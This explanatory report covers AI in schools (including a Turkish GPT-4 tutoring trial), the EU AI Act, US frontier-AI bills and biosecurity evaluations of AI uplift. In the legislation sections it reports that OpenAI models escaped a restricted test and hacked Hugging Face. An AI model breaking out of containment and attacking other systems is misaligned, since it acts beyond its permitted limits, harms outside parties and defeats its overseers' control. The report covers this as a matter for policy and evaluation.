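Some of the slower parts of the education system have begun to adapt. The American Federation of Teachers and several large AI developers set up a National Academy for AI Instruction, which held its first training session in March 2026 and hopes to reach 400,000 teachers, according to Vilcarino (2026) in *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* This speeds up training, but it also means that AI companies help teach teachers how to judge the companies' own products. Klein (2026) reported in *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* that by November 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out, most programmes that train new teachers offered at least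 some instruction on AI.

### A trial of AI tutoring in Turkey

While schools were writing rules, few people knew whether chatbots helped students learn. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on the question, run at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, from ninth to eleventh grade, took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's syllabus.

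In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely matched one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

The researchers varied only the practice period, randomly assigning whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others had laptops with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group used "GPT Tutor", which looked identical but had different hidden instructions. These told GPT-4 to give hints but never the full solution, and included the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes, which the school's teachers had written.

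Both tools greatly improved practice scores. Classes without AI averaged 0.28 out of 1. GPT Base raised this by 0.14, or 48%, and GPT Tutor by 0.36, or 127%. On the exam, classes without AI averaged 0.32, and those that had practised with GPT Base scored 0.05, or 17%, lower. GPT Tutor's safeguards removed this harm but produced no measurable gain, as its classes scored about the same as those without AI.

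GPT-4 may have harmed students' learning by teaching them wrong methods, or students may have copied its answers without thinking. To test these explanations, Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, as they would if students were copying. But when GPT Base made logical errors on a practice problem, students did no worse on the matching exam question, as they would be expected to if they had learned its faulty reasoning. The message logs show that students with GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer, which also suggests copying.

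Students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning and exam results. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they had not.

The trial was well designed, but it took place in only one school. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial does not show what students remembered months later. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, the hints and the teachers' solutions, and the results cannot show which had more effect.

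### Evidence about superseded models

The researchers posted their working paper on 18 July 2024, about half a year after the term ended. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version on 1 July 2025. By then GPT-4 was more than two years old, and students could no longer choose it in ChatGPT because OpenAI had replaced it. A school that waited for the peer-reviewed article would have waited through two whole school years.

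The wait can be longer in medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication, across 11,628 medical papers. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months by mid-2026. The median for randomised trials, the most trusted kind of evidence, was 21 months.

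Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the choice of model explains more of the lag in randomised trials than the time careful trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research, although this group included only 22 trials. Researchers could therefore close part of the gap by committing to the newest model available when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can swap the model. The Turkish trial used a leading model, so almost all its delay came after the classes had finished.

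The problem extends to education research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, so publication delay is not counted. In the typical paper, the tested model trailed the best one by about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing every year. Most papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the gap was only about a third as large.

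A busy head teacher would probably not notice any of this. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined a hand-picked set of 40 publications and found only three that had clearly repeated their tests on a newer model. The newest model tested was typically 395 days old at publication in the journal articles, compared with 56 days in the preprints.

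GPT-4's 51% success rate on school mathematics is now a historical result, but the harm from copying is likely to last longer because it did not depend on the model's mistakes. A more accurate chatbot might even make the harm worse, since students who copy would get full marks on practice problems and have less reason to suspect a problem with their learning.

### Quick rules, slow skills

A school district can block a website in an afternoon, and New York City blocked ChatGPT only about five weeks after its release. But schools may still have to rush to carry out a new rule. Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's student AI ban* reported that the city's 2026 moratorium on student AI use required 38 software companies to remove AI features from their products, and could leave staff to work out the logistics as they went.

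The greater weakness of such rules is that they apply mainly inside school. Principals told the Chicago researchers that students used AI mostly for homework help and drafting essays. In a June 2026 poll, just over half of teachers said their students did not use it in class at all, according to NPR's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). Banning AI on school devices therefore leaves most student use unaffected.

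To deal with AI use in homework, schools have to change what they ask students to do and how they assess it. Instead of marking essays written at home, teachers can watch students draft them in class or question them about how they reached their arguments. These methods take up lesson time and require new marking schemes and staff who know how to use them. By 2026, training did not yet cover these changes and dealt largely with saving teachers time. One educator complained to Education Week that schools "can't stop with efficiencies" when teachers needed help with teaching and assessment. In the Gallup survey, 58% of teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

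GPT Tutor gives some idea of the work involved. Its safeguards depended on teachers writing out solutions and likely mistakes for every problem, and the experiment covered only about 15% of one subject for one term.

Administrators also had other problems to deal with. Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, an organisation that trains educators, told Langreo that districts were struggling with poor results, students' mental health and staff shortages, and that AI had not been part of most leaders' own education. Some teachers had little interest in learning about AI. When Education Week asked 651 teachers in early 2026 how eager they were to learn about using it in their teaching, 37% answered "slightly" or "not at all".

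### Could schools have learned any other way?

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly argue that describing ChatGPT to schools could not have prepared them for it. Teachers had to see what students did with it, and no small trial would have shown how millions of teenagers behave at home with a free chatbot. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, now has her students ask ChatGPT about an animal and check its answer against reliable sources, a lesson she could hardly have designed without the tool. Banks's reversal also came after people had spent months trying ChatGPT and finding uses for it.

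But the Turkish students used GPT-4 for weeks and misjudged its effect on them. Their practice scores rose, so the tool seemed to work, and it took an exam and a comparison group to show otherwise. Public opinion may catch up eventually. The share of American middle-school students who worried that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% during 2025, according to RAND surveys reported by Education Week (2026). Yet, as RAND's Heather Schwartz pointed out there, worry is not proof of harm. People gain experience by using AI, but somebody still has to work out what that experience shows, and OpenAI's argument largely assumes this will happen.

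This experiment also did not need a public release. The researchers gave students a restricted version of GPT-4 on supervised laptops, which they could have done under a private agreement like those OpenAI's partners had for GPT-2. With a few months of early access, teachers and exam boards would have learned that homework essays were no longer reliable evidence of a student's ability, and that detectors would not solve the problem.

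It is less certain how much that would have helped. It would probably have let some districts avoid emergency bans and examiners change a few assignments in time. But it would not have trained the teaching profession, given that 42% of teachers still had no training more than three years after ChatGPT arrived. Schools needed money, staff time and someone in charge of training, which a later release date would not have supplied.

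New York's moratorium at least comes with a plan for using the time. A coalition of students, parents, educators and outside experts will study the moratorium's effects and publish recommendations. Up to 50,000 high-school students will try five AI programmes under supervision, most of them for less than an hour a week. One year is just about enough for a good experiment, since Bastani and colleagues went from their first classes to a working paper in less time than that. But the city's announcement does not mention comparison classes. All the pilots are in high schools, so when officials decide next year whether nine-year-olds should use AI in class, most of their new evidence about its use will come from teenagers.

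## The EU AI Act and the US Congress: making law while the technology changes

New York City blocked ChatGPT in its schools, unblocked it and then restricted students' use of AI, all in under four years. Over the same period, the European Union finished its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, but struggled to keep it current and amended it before most of its rules applied. The US Congress waited until the dangers were clearer and still could not agree. It considered dozens of bills on AI safety, but by early December 2026 it had enacted none that governed frontier models.

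### Five years of the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and place heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Most other uses would face few duties or none.

This scheme suited language models badly because the same model can sort job applications, write essays and find faults in computer code. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows.

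| Date | The law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Developers can use GPT-3; ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| December 2023 | Negotiators settle the rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT is a year old, GPT-4 nine months |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the final text | GPT-4 is 16 months old |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | Agents reliably finish some programming tasks that take people just under ten minutes |
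| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | Companies cannot rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | OpenAI's models have just broken out of a test and hacked another company |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, apply | Unknown |
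| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices, apply | Unknown |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission published a plan to simplify the Act, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament and national ministers adopted it in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, and gave companies 16 more months to prepare for the rules on uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

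Some effects of this delay will continue after it ends. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply. (Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.) A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it outside the high-risk rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Collingridge warned that technologies become entrenched while regulators wait, and this exemption protects systems launched before the rules apply.

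### Keeping the Act current

The drafters expected AI to change and included several ways to update the Act. One is the *delegated act*, through which the Commission can amend non-essential parts of an EU law by itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can use this power to update the annex that lists high-risk uses. Tekla Emborg, writing for Verfassungsblog in 2023, described a dispute over how far the power should go. The Commission had asked only to change the uses listed under fixed headings, such as law enforcement, while Parliament wanted to let it add new headings too.

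The final Act contains the narrower version. The Commission can add a new kind of policing software to the list, but covering a field that the drafters left out requires a new law. The biggest changes of 2026 also required one, which postponed the high-risk rules and banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. That law took eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for the EU, since the original Act took more than three years. But a leading developer can release several models in that time.

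Technical standards have fallen furthest behind. The Act sets general requirements, and standards are meant to turn them into things an engineer can check. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. By then the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

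For those models, the Act relies on a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. Independent experts led the drafting, and the code appeared in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply. It is probably the most successful of the Act's adaptive parts, because it is easier to revise than a statute and arrived in time for companies to use. But signing it does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

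The EU appointed the AI Act's scientific panel, 60 experts who advise on frontier models and their risks, only in June 2026, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The Commission therefore had to judge frontier models without the panel for the first ten months that the Act's duties applied to providers of general-purpose models. The panel was in place when the Commission gained the power to fine those providers that August.

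### Why the EU ran late

A failure to understand AI mostly explains the missing chapter in the 2021 draft, although developers had been using GPT-3 for ten months when the Commission published the draft. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when the Act passed, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". Some of these delays had other causes.

The standards are probably late for more than one reason. It is hard to specify how accurate or robust a recruitment system must be while researchers still disagree about how to measure either. The standards bodies also began work while legislators were still changing the requirements.

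Enforcement suffered more from a lack of people and offices. The Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 staff in September 2026, and some member states were slow to set up national authorities. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. But as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out, national authorities gained their enforcement powers only in August 2026, and a country without an authority still could not use them.

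The postponement was a political choice. The amending law cites delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities, and both problems were real. But legislators could have delayed only the duties that lacked a standard, or paid for the missing staff. They chose a general delay when many European leaders feared that regulation would hold back European companies. President Emmanuel Macron of France had warned in early 2025 that Europe might have the world's best regulations and still "won't be regulating anything" if every leading company was American or Chinese.

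Even critics who wanted lighter rules were disappointed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told The New York Times that the Act's backers had aimed "to pass the law and think about implementation later".

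It is unclear whether 16 months will be enough. The new dates are fixed, so the high-risk rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The first standard arrived only 14 months before that date.

### The testing exemption

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was doubtful whether regulators could use the Act against OpenAI.

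The exemption follows the logic of product safety law, which regulates products on sale and largely leaves prototypes to the manufacturer. A faulty prototype of a toaster, for example, rarely hurts anyone outside the building where it is tested. But an AI agent that can use computers may harm strangers during testing, so the public may need protection before the agent is released.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and the EU published the Omnibus three days later. Legislators had already finished the text, so they could not use it to respond to the breach. The Commission also had no power to fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August.

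Breaking into someone else's computers is still a crime in most countries, even during a test, and, as in Bennett Moses's example of murder with a new device, the tool makes little difference. But prosecution comes after the damage, and hacking laws usually require that a person meant to break in, which is hard to show when an agent did something its operators had not planned.

To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it try. If a rule required permission for every test, companies might run fewer of these. A narrower rule would cover only containment. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, suggests requiring developers to test dangerous models in sealed environments, as laboratories must do with deadly pathogens.

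### Congress after Mythos

American legislators started later. In April 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House of Representatives, read Anthropic's warning that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. During votes that day she walked across the House floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI. By 4 June they had published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act.

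The draft covered frontier model developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. IAPP's *A View from DC* explains that it relied on private auditors to examine models after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to this ban. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

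The draft could have gone to eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills carrying most of the package had passed the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It went to a different committee and stayed there. Obernolte called the effort "a frustratingly slow process".

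Ignorance explains only a small part of Congress's delay. Some members did want to put off a technically complicated subject until after the November elections. Others did not want to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation, companies lobbied hard, and the two parties disagreed about state laws. On 16 September, ten members from both parties reminded House leaders that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Congress had workable bills to consider, just as the American states had a workable model in Germany's compensation scheme for injured workers, which they were slow to copy.

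The Democrats then won both houses in November, and more proposals followed. In early December they stood as follows.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Bill in committee; Trahan is revising it | Risk plans, incident reports, independent reviews |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Bill in committee | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and government can order it |
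| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Bill in committee | Government review before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Outline; text to follow | Outside testing, incident reports, emergency powers |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Kelly | Framework | Hazard levels, each with required safeguards |
| Liability for AI agents | Hawley | Plan announced in September | Developers and users liable for recklessness |

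Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the act applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

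The bill also covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would exempt a powerful new model during its first months on sale, when people know least about it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to closing the testing gap. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November. According to Kornbluh, testers assigned by the government would check a model before the company released it or used it widely internally. That should cover an unreleased model that engineers use every day, though perhaps not one that a small team is still testing. The proposal would also make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, and let states pass stricter laws.

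Senator Mark Kelly's framework, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from the management of nuclear materials and pathogens. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, much as federal supervisors do at large banks.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, would rely more on the courts. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he proposes making companies liable for damage caused by AI agents they recklessly designed, and users liable for damage when they recklessly deploy agents. His proposal would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Hawley's subcommittee discussed liability on 30 September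 but did not agree on what to do next.

Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her revision of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A frontier safety law in 2027 will therefore probably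 need his signature or many Republican votes.

### Designs for faster law

Legislators cannot predict what AI will do in three years, but they can decide in advance what happens if work on the rules is late. The simplest step is to give an agency a deadline. The Lieu–Moran bill allows 90 days for the first rules, and Kelly's framework allows six months for the hazard levels. Deadlines alone are weak, as the two missed dates for European standards showed. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

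Kornbluh would back up deadlines with default rules that take effect if an agency is late. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards in time, a ban on disposing of the waste on land would take effect. This gave the companies that produced the waste a strong reason to want the agency to finish.

A default can also favour the developer. The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the company could release the model if the government ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a similar arrangement in another proposal because it would bind companies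 only as far as the testing agency had the capacity to test their models.

The opposite default, barring release until the agency finishes its review, would let an understaffed or hostile agency block every model. A better default might allow release on cautious terms written in advance, such as access for a limited group of users. The company could start selling, and both sides would have a reason to complete the review.

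The original EU AI Act worked much like a law with a strict default, because its high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. As the date approached and the standards were still missing, legislators postponed it. This suggests that an automatic rule puts pressure on an agency only if people believe the legislature will let it take effect.

Expiry dates put the pressure on the legislature instead. The June draft's limit on state laws would have ended after three years unless its supporters won another vote in Congress to renew it. But three years is a long time in AI. A limit that began in December 2023, when GPT-4 was nine months old, would still be in force in early December 2026. Rules that work can also expire because a divided legislature cannot agree to renew them.

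A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company try out a product while a regulator watches and advises. It is one of the few ways for officials to learn before they have to decide. The AI Act requires each member state to have access to at least one sandbox, but the Omnibus moved the deadline back a year, to August 2027. Regulators may have only four months of experience with sandboxes when the rules for high-risk uses begin to apply. Sandboxes also suit a start-up's single medical product better than a frontier model with thousands of possible uses.

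Liability rules need the least updating because a court that asks whether a developer took reasonable care can judge a 2028 model by what developers know in 2028. In September senators were also debating a version of this standard that could apply before an accident, by letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit may make companies more careful, but no company could compensate everyone harmed in a large enough catastrophe.

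### What speed can cost

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that quick legislation will make AI safer. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he accepts that the Hugging Face breach raised real security concerns but thinks it does not show that a government kill switch is the right response. He expects officials to use the power badly or too late. He also fears that companies would treat the legal minimum as safe enough and stop competing to do better.

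The bill excludes structured testing, which gives some support to his complaint about haste. With more time, its sponsors might have asked whether it covered the incident they were responding to. But European legislators negotiated the AI Act for three years and left a similar gap, an exemption that fits poorly with agents able to act outside a test.

Fast procedures also move decisions away from elected bodies. Emborg acknowledges this about delegated acts, and answers that Parliament or the Council can block them or take the power back. That is a reasonable safeguard if members understand a technical change well enough to object within the time allowed. She is less convincing on legal certainty. She largely dismisses the worry that flexible rules will discourage investment, citing the billions Europe is spending on AI research, but research funding does not reduce a company's uncertainty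 about whether next year's list of high-risk uses will include its product.

The Omnibus, which the EU published nine days before the original deadline, caused this kind of uncertainty. A company that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 had paid early for duties that moved to December 2027, while one that had counted on a delay had saved money. If companies learn from this to wait, the next deadline will be harder to keep.

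Leaving the details to an agency has become riskier in the United States. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties into the statute. Specific duties are easier to enforce, but they go out of date sooner, and only Congress can change them.

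## Biosecurity specialists: forecasting and testing what AI can do

When researchers checked biosecurity specialists' forecasts in 2025, they found that the specialists had badly underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and badly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. These specialists, who try to prevent accidental and deliberate releases of dangerous pathogens, have a better claim than most legislators to know what AI can do in their field. They know which parts of laboratory work are hard, and they have spent several years studying whether chatbots make those parts easier for people with bad intentions.

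### A forecast for after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports the results. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 knew both biosecurity and laboratory research.

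For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. It also asked how their answers would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

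Most participants thought AI would not match the best team on the test until after 2030. The Institute then worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

If the experts' estimates were right, the risk of a major epidemic had just risen fivefold. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the Institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, the median was 0.3% again. The comparison is loose because the later group contained different people and its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, either specialists gave the test less weight once AI had passed it, or many did not know that it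 had. The later forecasters also disagreed with one another, and the middle half of their estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Many questions require interpreting an image.

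About three dozen virologists answered questions in their own specialties, with access to the internet, and on average got 22% right. The scoring is strict. A question can have several correct answers, and the test-taker has to select exactly the right set, so a virologist who finds only two out of three gets the question wrong. The score is useful for comparing people with models, but it doesn't show how often virologists misjudge problems at work.

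In the same test, o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% (SecureBio, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). In the latest result, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). This score excludes questions the model refused to answer, and SecureBio obtained it with some of the safeguards switched off. It therefore measures what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less help.

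The best scores have not risen much lately. In spring 2026 the leading models already scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio has written a second version of the test that is harder to pass by using shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on that version, so shortcuts probably do not explain its lead over the virologists.

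As long as AI did worse than experts on such tests, a company could cite the scores as evidence that its model posed little danger. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that companies could no longer do this once the models overtook the experts. That helped persuade several companies to add their extra safeguards in 2025. But a high score does not show that a novice could use the answers, and nobody had tested that on a large scale. Of the earlier laboratory studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), one had eight participants and another had ten.

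### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the first large trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

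The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included things they did not need. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic code, but used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main question was how many people would complete all three "core" tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

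| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five without it. One or two lucky participants could have reversed that order. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI had doubled the odds of success.

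Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

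### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. Parry and colleagues compared the median predictions with the actual results.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
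| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate and the superforecasters' the most, with the biosecurity experts' in between, though with only 17 virologists the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists' largest error was therefore overestimating what beginners could do without AI. They thought nearly a third of beginners could do this work with only the internet, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to learn.

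The trial's designers had made a similar mistake. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed and chose the number of participants accordingly, so the trial turned out too small. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters in the social sciences also tend to overestimate the effects that experiments find.

After the Institute told the forecasters the results, 65 answered the epidemic question again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The change was modest, but reasonable after a single trial with so few successes.

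### Why good answers did not help more

Novices don't get the full benefit of AI even on tasks outside the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered written and computer-based biology questions with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices with AI scored only 28%. One of the models they could use, o3, had scored 43.8% alone, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

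Virologists, who know which details matter and what to call them, wrote the VCT's questions. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it and judge the answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed people from Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

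Text is also a poor way to teach some skills. Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, probably because it is easier to learn a careful hand movement, or how to recognise healthy cells, by watching someone else. Biologists call this kind of skill *tacit knowledge*, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down.

The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have analyzed one. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so telling novices to use it more would probably not have been enough.

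In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenged the view, widely held when the trial came out, that it proved tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the lab work.

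But many of those 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was 41%, about twice what the first count implied. Choosing the pieces required only a computer, and the models had often given bad advice about it.

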